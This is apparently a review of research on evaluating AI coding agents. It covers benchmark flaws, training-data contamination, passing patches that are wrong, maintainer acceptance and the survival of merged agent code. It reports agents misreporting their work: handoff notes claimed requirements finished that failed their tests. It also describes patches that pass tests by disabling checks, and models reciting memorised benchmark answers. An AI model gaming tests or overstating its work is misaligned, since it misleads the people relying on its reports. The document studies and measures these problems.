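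The grading is also different. Each task has a list of criteria, such as "a cancelled job doesn't run again", with weights that add up to 1. An agent that meets criteria worth 0.7 usually scores 0.7. Some criteria are *blockers*, which limit the score if the agent fails them, for example to 0.6. A few tasks also have *gates*, conditions so basic that a maintainer would reject any change that broke them, such as leaving the project's own tests alone:

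```
score = 0                              if the agent fails a gate
      = the smaller of the total       if it fails a blocker
        earned and the task's limit
      = the total earned               otherwise
```

Seven models attempted each task five times, without internet access and with a limit of 1,000 steps. The table shows the best four.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full marks | Tasks with full marks at least once | Tasks with full marks all five times |
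|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |

The 67.3% includes partial credit, so the closest equivalent to a resolve rate is the 26.6% of runs in which Opus 5.5 met every criterion. Opus 5.5 had a higher average score than Astra, but the difference could be due to chance. Astra was more consistent and took far fewer steps, with a median of 33 compared with 160 for Opus 5.5.

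A benchmark that only ran ordinary tests would have missed some of the failures that lost marks. On one task about cancelling jobs in a queueing library, Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%. Without blockers and gates, Opus 5.5's overall score would have been 3.7 points higher.

Vrdoljak and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that current models found difficult, so these figures don't mean that agents fail three-quarters of ordinary requests. On DeepSWE, another set of 113 original tasks, Opus 5.5, Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all score between 71% and 73%. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the DeepSeek model got full marks in only 3% of its runs. The choice of tasks makes a large difference, but the scaffolds and grading also differ, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the tasks alone.

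The scoring may have favoured the agents, because Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded and repeated runs that reached the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and 55 by Gemini. A company that pays for such a run gets an unfinished patch or has to pay for another attempt.

### When the instructions are incomplete

An issue rarely contains everything a programmer needs to know. In a company, some requirements may be in an old chat and others known only to a colleague. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes a benchmark of 101 assignments that puts an agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues. Another language model plays the colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs.

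The agent starts with a short handoff text and has eight hours to work out the requirements, resolve contradictions between them, write and test the code, and leave a note on what it has done. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the necessary information is spread across six colleagues on average, and that the average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines in 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

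| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

None of the other eight models completed more than one assignment. DeepSeek V4 Pro usually didn't message its colleagues, so it obtained only about 2% of the requirements they held.

On average, Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions about a work item to the colleague responsible for it, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. One reason is that Opus never asked again in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague said they would answer later.

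Asking better questions wouldn't have been enough, however. When the researchers gave Astra all the requirements at the start, it passed about 79% of the tests but completed no more assignments than before. Among Opus 5.5's failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% failed because of its code, even though it had the information it needed.

The handoff notes were unreliable too. Opus marked 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them failed their tests.

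The simulated colleagues may be more or less helpful than real ones, and the researchers didn't compare them. An assignment of 3,000 lines is also far larger than most issues. A team would normally divide it into several pull requests and review each one, so people could catch a missing requirement early. SWE-CoWork is therefore a better guide to how well agents handle a whole project than to how well they fix a single bug.

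The benchmarks differ in both the size of the job and how much of it the agent has to work out:

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | Size of the reference solution |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | An issue, 195 words on average | 33 lines in 1.7 files, on average |
| SWE-Bench Pro | A detailed specification | Often several files |
| ExpertCrowd-SWE | A request, median 148 words | 471 lines in 4.5 files, median |
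| SWE-CoWork | A handoff text of about 200 words, and colleagues to ask | Almost 3,000 lines in 60 files, on average |

### Several repositories and private code

Some changes affect more than one repository. For instance, if a company renames a field in the data its server sends, the phone app that reads the field has to change too. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tests agents on 171 real changes of this kind from 165 repositories. For each task, the researchers checked that changing only some of the repositories wasn't enough. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of five models, resolved 58.48% on its first attempt. The most common type of failure, at 44.2%, was an inconsistency between repositories, such as two programs expecting different data.

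All of these repositories are public, except for some in Pro. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses companies' private code, which a model can't have seen during training. In one task, a billing service has stopped charging tax. The agent has to work out which of three tax rules applies to each business, recognise customers who are exempt, get some rates from an outside service and report each sale once the customer has paid. The instructions describe all this in ordinary business language, without naming any files.

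Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best, resolving 38.8% over eight runs per task, followed by GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex at 33.8%. There are only ten tasks, though, so always solving one task rather than never solving it would change an agent's score by 10 points. The results are good evidence that current agents have trouble with this kind of work, but not that either of these two is better at it than the other.

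## Does passing the tests mean that the issue is fixed?

Passing the tests often means that the issue is fixed, but test scores can mislead. A correct fix may fail the tests, a wrong one may pass, or the model may have seen the answer during training. All three have happened on SWE-bench Verified, even though engineers had screened its 500 tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

In one task from pylint, the tests reject correct fixes. Pylint comes with a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The maintainers' fix included a new function called `get_annotation`. Their tests import that function by name, but the issue doesn't mention it. If a patch solves the problem with a function of any other name, the tests fail with an import error.

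In a task from seaborn, a Python library for charts, a wrong fix passes the benchmark's test. The fix should let a curve-fitting function handle missing data, but the test only covers data with values missing from both x and y. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM agent's patch that removes missing values from x and y separately, then raises an error if the two lists differ in length. The patch passes the test but fails when only x has a missing value.

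GPT-5.2 drew on its memory of Django in a task whose tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. OpenAI found that the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter "around 4.1 or 4.2". This kind of memory doesn't help with an issue that nobody has fixed yet.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

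In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests required details of the code that the description didn't mention, as in the pylint example. In 26 (18.8%), they checked for behaviour that the description left out. The other seven had a mixture of problems.

In one SymPy task, the tests check for behaviour that the task description doesn't mention. A user reported that `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, sometimes missed the solution 0. The pull request that fixed this also fixed two other issues with the function, and its tests cover all three. The benchmark's description includes only the report about 0, so models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

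If no agent could pass any of the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score on Verified would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, or about 405 tasks. Agents would then have had little room left to improve, which would help explain why progress had slowed.

But the ceiling isn't firm. OpenAI called the flawed tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", and GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. If those 31 are among the 82, as seems likely, the ceiling is at least 449 tasks, or 89.8%. An agent could therefore score above 84%, but it would probably need to guess or remember some unstated details.

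The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and that unfair tests are one reason for failing. o3 consistently solved the other 362 tasks, so their tests can't reject every correct fix. Those tests may still accept wrong fixes, but OpenAI didn't look for that in tasks that o3 could pass.

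### Answers from memory

The same audit looked for *contamination*, the presence of benchmark problems or their solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each Verified task. GPT-5 had the reference patch and 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it had memorized. A separate model rated how much was revealed, and another check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away.

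All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of the Django task about usernames that end in a line break, and it returned the description, the corrected pattern and the right line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from an Astropy task word for word. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of another Django description and supplied the exact condition the maintainers had added.

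OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model had memorized. A model that reproduces a patch after some prompting might not do so during an ordinary run, though GPT-5.2 evidently did in the `edit_only` case. OpenAI says it found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it didn't say how much more likely.

Comparing old tasks with new ones doesn't settle this. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) collected issues from after the models' training ended. SWE-agent with GPT-4 resolved 0.55% of them, compared with 12.47% of the original SWE-bench. But the new set also left out issues whose text or comments contained the solution, and the remaining ones may have been harder. Wu and colleagues make the same objection to any comparison between an older benchmark and a newer one.

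SWE-Bench Pro seems to have less of this problem. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases there, and no model could reproduce a complete reference patch. But some signs of it remain. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, notes that OpenAI attached a warning about memorisation to GPT-5.5's Pro score when it announced the model, and that Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.7 flagged some problems in both Pro and Verified.

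A patch that the model remembers from training can still be correct. Contamination is therefore weak evidence about whether the issues in a benchmark were fixed, but it makes the score a poor guide to how the model will do on new bug reports.

### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks too. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had AI agents with access to the code investigate each flagged task several times, with a researcher making the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27% of the public tasks). In a separate review, five software engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken (34%). OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%, which led it to withdraw its recommendation.

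The best score on these tasks was 80.3%, or 587 passes. That is more than the number of tasks that weren't broken:

| | Engineers' count | Agents' and researcher's count |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 249 | 200 |
| Other tasks | 482 | 531 |
| Fewest possible passes on broken tasks | 587 − 482 = 105 | 587 − 531 = 56 |

By the engineers' count, the best model passed at least 105 broken tasks, even if it solved all the others. If it failed a tenth of the others, it would have passed 153 broken tasks.

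Passing "broken" tasks doesn't prove that the model cheated, because "broken" covers several different faults. In some tasks the tests check too little, which makes them easier to pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of these, at least 36 of its passes were on tasks with a different main fault, such as overly strict tests, missing requirements or a misleading description.

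A model can pass such a task without having remembered the answer. It may follow the project's naming habits and happen to choose the name that the tests expect. The engineers may also have judged some tasks too harshly, since the two reviews disagreed about a fair number of them. But the model may instead have remembered the answer, and the totals don't show which of these explanations is correct.

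They also don't show how well the model did on the sound tasks. It could have solved anywhere from 338 of those 482 tasks (70%), if it passed all 249 broken ones, to all 482, if it passed only 105 broken ones. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so nobody outside the company can work out the actual figure. The later score of 99.4% on the repaired version of Pro suggests that bad tasks caused many of the remaining failures, although it came from a newer model.

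### How many passing patches are wrong?

OpenAI's audits mostly concerned tasks that models failed. Other researchers have examined the patches that passed, and found that many of them were wrong.

Some incorrect patches pass because SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. This is easy to fix by running all of the project's tests. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) did this for 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified, ignoring tests of coding style and tests that gave inconsistent results. It found that 68 patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference patch passed.

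The same researchers then built PatchDiff, which compares an agent's patch with the reference patch by having a small model, GPT-4o mini, write tests that only one of them passes. It found that 260 of the agents' patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the reference. Two programs can behave differently without either being wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and four correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issues didn't specify the correct behaviour.

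One of the wrong patches was for SymPy. In a mode that turns off automatic simplification, creating an ordinary point raised an error about imaginary coordinates. The agent's patch disabled the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode, which removed the error but also let SymPy accept points that did have imaginary coordinates. Like this one, half of the 22 wrong patches made the requested change but broke something else. Only six were partial fixes.

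A typical undecided case involved Matplotlib, a library for charts. A user couldn't save a figure to a file because it contained a canvas, a kind of object that Python can't save. The agent's patch left the canvas empty when the figure was reloaded, while the maintainers' patch kept it accessible. A maintainer would probably know which behavior the user needed, but neither the agent nor the researchers could tell from the issue.

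Wang and colleagues estimate from their sample that 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which would inflate the agents' scores by about six percentage points. The 11% estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all the undecided patches were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31%.

Later, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found more errors by using more demanding tests. GPT-5 wrote tests for the code that each reference patch affects, then produced subtly faulty versions of the patch and wrote further tests to catch any that still passed. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 best agents on Verified. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

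In one of these tasks, Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The original test used the password `secret`, which is already text, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert the password. They would crash for anyone whose settings gave the password as a number, such as 12345.

Stronger tests can also be unfair. Yu and colleagues found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, their new tests required something specific to the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Leaving the 53 tasks out instead gives 1,683 rejections, or 15.2%. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found mostly faulty logic (47) and incomplete fixes (35). They had no category for acceptable patches, so this doesn't show how many of the rejected patches were acceptable.

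The researchers repeated the exercise on 150 Pro tasks. The agents' scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on Verified, so the tests for Pro's harder tasks are evidently no better.

Yu's earlier and more cautious project, *UTBoost*, found weak tests in only 26 Verified tasks, and 92 of the 584 passing patches on those tasks were wrong. It also found a more basic fault in the program that SWE-bench uses to read test results from a log. The program misread entries that ran over two lines, and in one case it treated the words "Regression for #9362" as the name of a test. With a corrected program, 79 patches on Verified that had counted as passes were found to have failed.

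In the oldest of these studies, Aleithan and colleagues compared 251 passing patches by SWE-agent and GPT-4 with the reference patches and found 160 suspicious. Of these, 78 (31% of the 251) were wrong, incomplete or in a different place from the reference patch. The other 82 were suspicious because the issue or its comments already contained the solution, but copying a solution from an issue is a good way to fix it. The study reported the most alarming result of the group, that the agent's resolve rate on SWE-bench fell from 12.47% to 3.97%, after removing both kinds of patch.

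Some of those 78 may also have been correct. One of the study's examples of a wrong fix is for a Django class that stores its items in a dictionary. The maintainers reversed the dictionary and the agent reversed the dictionary's keys, which produces the same result in Python.

| Study | Passing patches | Method | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251 by one agent, SWE-bench | Comparison with the reference patch by hand | 31% |
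| Wang and colleagues | 877 by three agents, Verified | All of the project's own tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | Tests by a model, then judgement by hand | About 11%, or up to 31% |
| *UTBoost* | 584 on 26 Verified tasks with weak tests | Tests by a model, then judgement by hand | 15.8% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 11,041 by 30 agents, Verified | More demanding tests by a model | 19.8% |

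The studies cover different agents and tasks, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Across Verified, between a tenth and a fifth of the passing patches were probably wrong. The exact share depends on which unstated requirements one counts as part of an issue.

None of these studies covers the agents of late 2026. *SecProbe* (2026), a more recent study, deals with security holes rather than ordinary issues. Out of 100 patches that passed the tests, an expert reviewed only those on which two automated ratings clearly disagreed, and judged 8 incomplete. There may have been more among the patches the expert didn't review.

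Outside a benchmark, an agent usually has to write its own tests for an issue. In an experiment described by Wu and colleagues, 50 of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-written tests failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When the model could use the generated tests to revise its work, 251 patches passed them, but 64 of these failed the hidden tests. The revisions therefore produced eight more patches that passed both sets of tests and 14 more that passed only the generated ones. For GPT-4o, the increases were nine and 13, respectively. A model-written test can repeat the misunderstanding behind the patch, in which case passing it is weak evidence that the issue is fixed.

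### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can also work and still be unfit to merge. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has studied this twice.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a simple agent loop, on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to resolve each issue. The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR excluded runs in which the agent had found the finished pull request on GitHub.

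METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and decided that none could be merged as it was. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one didn't work properly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four acceptable, about a third of the time it took to resolve a typical issue from scratch. Four pull requests are too few for a reliable percentage, and the reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects.

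The second study was much larger and, unlike the first, used maintainers. METR (2026) paid four of them, from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, to review 296 pull requests by five models on 95 Verified tasks. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By METR's counts, 265 of the pull requests had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know which pull requests came from a person. They could accept a pull request or request changes and give a main reason.

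The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. Reviewers often disagree about code. In an earlier study that Wu and colleagues cite, five developers judged each of 189 patches, and all five agreed on only 118. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a model that had 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

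After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted around four in ten passing patches.

The maintainers refused patches mainly because they didn't resolve the issue properly, broke other code, or were of poor quality, meaning that they were badly written or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, mainly because of poor quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, while GPT-5 did noticeably worse on quality than the Claude models. Every patch refused for faulty behaviour had passed the tests, which fits the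 evidence on weak tests.

METR also checked whether valid patches had failed the tests. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue. OpenAI, by contrast, found that most of the tasks it audited had unfair tests. The results may differ because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR's small sample wasn't random and probably contained many ordinary failures.

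METR removed leftover debugging files from the agents' patches and told the maintainers not to mind missing tests, both of which favoured the agents. However, the agents were at a disadvantage because the maintainers couldn't run the projects' automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches.

The agents' most important disadvantage was that they couldn't respond to review. The human patches in the study had already been reviewed and corrected, while the agents' patches were first drafts. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable code, and it expects that better instructions would have solved many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study also dates from 2025, so current agents may do better than the results suggest.

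Still, many of the refused patches needed more than minor fixes. METR also asked the maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. Even when it counted every patch that was more than 80% of the way there as a success, the models' adjusted scores were only about half their test scores.

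## How often do maintainers merge these pull requests, and does the code last?

METR paid maintainers to judge agents' patches, but researchers can also count how often maintainers accept them in their ordinary work on GitHub. Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset in which Li and colleagues collected over 900,000 pull requests by five agents. The more detailed studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests that the agents opened between 24 December 2024 and 30 July 2025 in 2,807 repositories with over 100 stars. For this subset, AIDev also includes the comments, reviews, commits and linked issues.

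Few of the pull requests in AIDev have a linked issue, so its merge rates describe agents' pull requests in general. AIDev doesn't cover AutoPR or Sweep, and none of the studies based on it gives a merge rate for either.

### How AIDev recognises an agent

To find the pull requests, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, searched GitHub for traces that each agent leaves:

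| Agent | Trace |
|---|---|
| Codex | A branch name starting with `codex/` |
| Copilot | A branch name starting with `copilot/`, and Copilot's own account |
| Cursor | A branch name starting with `cursor/` |
| Devin | Devin's bot account |
| Claude Code | The words "Co-Authored-By: Claude" in the description |

If a developer renames the branch or deletes the co-author line, the search misses the pull request. Researchers may then count it among the "human" pull requests they use for comparison, which may also include code that someone copied from a chatbot. This mixing probably makes agents and people look more alike than they are.

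The search can also attribute a person's work to an agent, because a developer can write code on a branch that Codex created. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a check of 325 merged pull requests. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, though in about a quarter of these the work was mixed. Another 6.2% were a person's work, and the rest were unclear.

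### Merge rates by agent

Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, give these figures for the subset:

| Agent | Pull requests | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 18,004 | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1,005 | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 271 | 59.0% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 2,595 | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 2,139 | 43.0% |
| All five | 33,596 | 24,014 | 71.5% |

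Codex opened almost two-thirds of the pull requests, so the overall rate mostly reflects Codex. The other four agents together come to 51%.

These rates count open pull requests as unmerged. The last merge or closure in the data came less than four hours after an agent opened the last pull request, so maintainers had little time to deal with those opened in late July. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts about 31,300 closed pull requests in the subset, which implies that people merged about 77% of those. A pull request closed without being merged isn't necessarily bad, because many close without review.

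Maintainers merge people's pull requests somewhat more often than agents' pull requests. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers closed pull requests from 489 Python projects up to November 2025. The projects merged 77% of the agents' pull requests and about 85% of the human ones. An earlier study by Watanabe and colleagues, which Siddiq and colleagues cite, found a similar gap in 157 projects, which merged 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of people's.

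Claude Code's rate in that study is 25 percentage points higher than its rate in AIDev. A difference this large for the same agent suggests that the rates depend heavily on which pull requests a study includes.

### Why the rates don't rank the agents

The agents open pull requests at different points in the work. When a maintainer assigns an issue to Copilot, it opens a draft pull request on its own. Developers usually run Codex, Cursor and Claude Code themselves, so they can look at the code and discard it before any pull request exists.

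Suppose two agents each write 100 patches, and 60 of each agent's patches are good. One agent opens a pull request for every patch, and maintainers merge the good ones, so its merge rate is 60%. The other agent's users throw away 30 of the 40 bad patches before opening pull requests for the rest. Maintainers merge 60 of those 70, or 86%, although the two agents are equally good.

Many developers also merge their own agents' work. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the same account opened and merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of merged human ones. A different account merged the other merged agent pull requests, about 5,400 or 16% of the subset. That share overstates how often an independent person accepted the code, because Copilot and Devin use their own bot accounts. A developer who asks Copilot for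 a fix and then merges it is therefore counted as a different account.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that 57.7% of the merges in the subset came within six minutes of the pull request's opening. Some of the developers had presumably read the code beforehand, but they had then already decided to use it, so the merge is little evidence of what an independent maintainer would have thought.

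Projects also differ in how they treat pull requests. Russo measured this with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between repositories:

```
ICC = B / (B + W)

B = variance between repositories
W = variance among pull requests in the same repository
```

Russo compared pull requests from agents and people in 280 repositories that had at least ten from each, adjusting for the size of the pull request and some features of the repository. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the remaining variation in an outcome that lies between repositories. It ranges from 0, when the repository makes no difference, to 1, when all pull requests in a repository fare the same. For the logarithm of the time until someone merged or closed the pull request, the ICC was 1.09 / (1.09 + 2.53) = 0.30 for agents and 0.62 / (0.62 + 3.00) = 0.17 for people.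 For whether a project rejected the pull request, it was 0.27 for agents and 0.13 for people.

The project therefore predicts whether a pull request is merged better for agents than for people. Russo couldn't identify the reason. Written rules can't explain much of this pattern, since only 7 of 316 repositories had a policy on AI contributions in force. Whether the developer who launched the agent belonged to the project accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in rejection.

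Only 8.3% of the repositories in the subset had pull requests from more than one agent, so a merge rate that pools all the projects can't separate an agent from the projects that use it. The mix of projects can even reverse a ranking, as in this invented example:

| | Lenient project | Strict project | Both projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
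| Agent B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 59 of 100 (59%) |

Agent B has a higher merge rate in each project, but agent A's overall merge rate is 21 percentage points higher because most of its pull requests went to the more lenient project.

Similarly, in the Python data, projects merged 90% of Codex's closed pull requests and 76% of Claude Code's, but the order reverses after adjusting for differences between projects. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which the odds of a merge depend on the agent, the repository and how long the project had been using agents. For an average repository, the model estimates a merge rate of 84.3% for Claude Code, 73.5% for Codex, 63.9% for Cursor, 59.6% for Copilot and 43.0% for Devin.

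Claude Code's lead over Codex could be due to chance (p = 0.18) and is based on only about 200 pull requests by Claude Code. Its leads over the other three are statistically significant. But the statistical model can't adjust for patches that developers discarded before opening a pull request, and it doesn't adjust for the type of task, so this isn't a fair ranking either.

The researchers also divided each project's use of agents into four equal periods. The estimated merge rate stayed between 64% and 68%, with no significant differences. Maintainers' willingness to accept agents' work therefore doesn't seem to have changed much as they got used to it.

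Of the five agents, Copilot comes closest to turning issues into pull requests on its own, so its merge rate is the most relevant. Its 43.0% merge rate covers little more than the first ten weeks after launch and counts open drafts as failures. In the Python data, which run to November and exclude open pull requests, its rate is 69% (874 of 1,259). Neither figure includes pull requests from the much stronger models of late 2026.

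### How often merged code needs fixing

Maintainers sometimes merge code that doesn't work. To find out whether merged code worked, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, studied repositories with at least 500 stars. For each merged pull request, they searched the next 30 days for a bug-fix pull request that changed at least one of the same files. They ignored files that almost every pull request changes, such as changelogs.

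The researchers found a candidate fix for 22.9% of merged agent pull requests, but most candidates were unrelated to any fault in the earlier change. They therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether each candidate fixed a problem that the earlier pull request had introduced. One researcher rechecked 60 of the model's positive answers and found that 54 were correct.

Over the same period, 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges needed a fix of this kind, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

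Some of the gap may reflect how easy it is to ask an agent for a fix. The agent that wrote the original code also opened 69.6% of the fixes to merged agent pull requests. People may have ignored similar small faults in their own code or fixed them without opening a pull request.

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code for longer. They collected commits merged into 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. For each added line, they recorded whether and when a later commit changed or deleted it. They sorted these later commits by purpose, using the files changed and keywords in the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases.

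*Hazard ratios* compare how often later commits change agents' lines and people's lines in the same repository. A ratio of 1.5 means that, at any given time, a later commit is 50% more likely to change a remaining line written by an agent than one written by a person.

| Type of later change | Hazard ratio, agents against people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any change or deletion | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
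| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Security fix | 1.20 | 0.82–1.75 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

Developers didn't change agents' lines significantly more often than people's overall, but they fixed bugs in agents' lines about 50% more often. By 180 days after the merge, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Reverts, which undo an earlier commit, were too rare for a clear result. Agents' true revert rate could be anywhere from about half to three and a half times the human rate.

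Xia and Miller counted changed lines in any commit and found that people made more than half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues attribute 69.6% of bug fixes to the same agent, but they counted only fixes that came as pull requests.

In projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review, developers changed agent-written lines more often relative to human-written ones. Each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with an increase of about 6% in this relative rate. This may be because review catches faults, but the evidence is weak, since unreviewed merges and five other project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

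Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no such disadvantage for agents. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with as many human ones from the same projects and periods by tracing later bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the faulty lines. In every period, a slightly smaller share of the agents' pull requests contained such a commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last period and was negligible even then.

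They identified bug fixes by words such as "fix" and "fail" in commit messages, a crude method that can produce false matches. Rahman and colleagues give an example from their earlier study, *Will It Survive?* (2026). If the search accepts parts of words, the keyword `auth` also matches "Co-authored-by", the line that agents add to their commits. This mistake doubled the measured difference between the reasons for changing agents' code and the reasons for changing people's code.

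When Rahman and colleagues repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data, the result for corrections depended on how they classified the commits. Xia and Miller's finding may still be right, because their classifier agreed closely with a person on a sample of 100 commits. Takerngsaksiri's team, who checked the content of each candidate fix, also found more fixes to agents' code. On balance, agents' code merged in 2025 probably needed somewhat more correction than people's.

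### Whether teams soon replace it

Merged code from agents seems to last at least as long as people's, despite the worry that teams accept "disposable" code from agents quickly and then rewrite it. *Will It Survive?* followed the 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. By the end of 2025, later commits had changed an average of 28.0% of the lines in each agent pull request and 34.5% in each human one. Within the same repositories, commits changed agents' lines at 0.83 times the rate of people's (the hazard ratio). Code by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code lasted longer than people's code, while Devin's lasted about as long.

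These results depend on choices such as which files to count. Many projects keep copies of other projects' code, and updating a copy can replace all its lines at once. Such copies and automatically generated files made up 34.1% of people's lines but less than 4% of agents'. If every line counts equally, including these files raises the share of human lines that later commits changed from 30.1% to 50.3%. Agents' code then appears to last far longer than people's, mainly because people had added more copied code.

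Rahman and colleagues later ran 88 versions of the analysis with different choices. Code by Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code changed sooner than human code in almost none of them. The result for Devin depended on the statistical method. When the researchers compared its code with human code across repositories and treated every line as independent evidence, Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 versions. A single commit often changes many lines in a repository, and when they accounted for this, Devin's code changed sooner in only three versions. Comparisons within repositories showed no difference.

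Code can also last because nobody uses it. For example, Phoenix put generic code into invented files that the rest of the project didn't use. If a maintainer merged that code, it might stay unchanged for years, and a survival study would count it as a success.

### Security and maintainability

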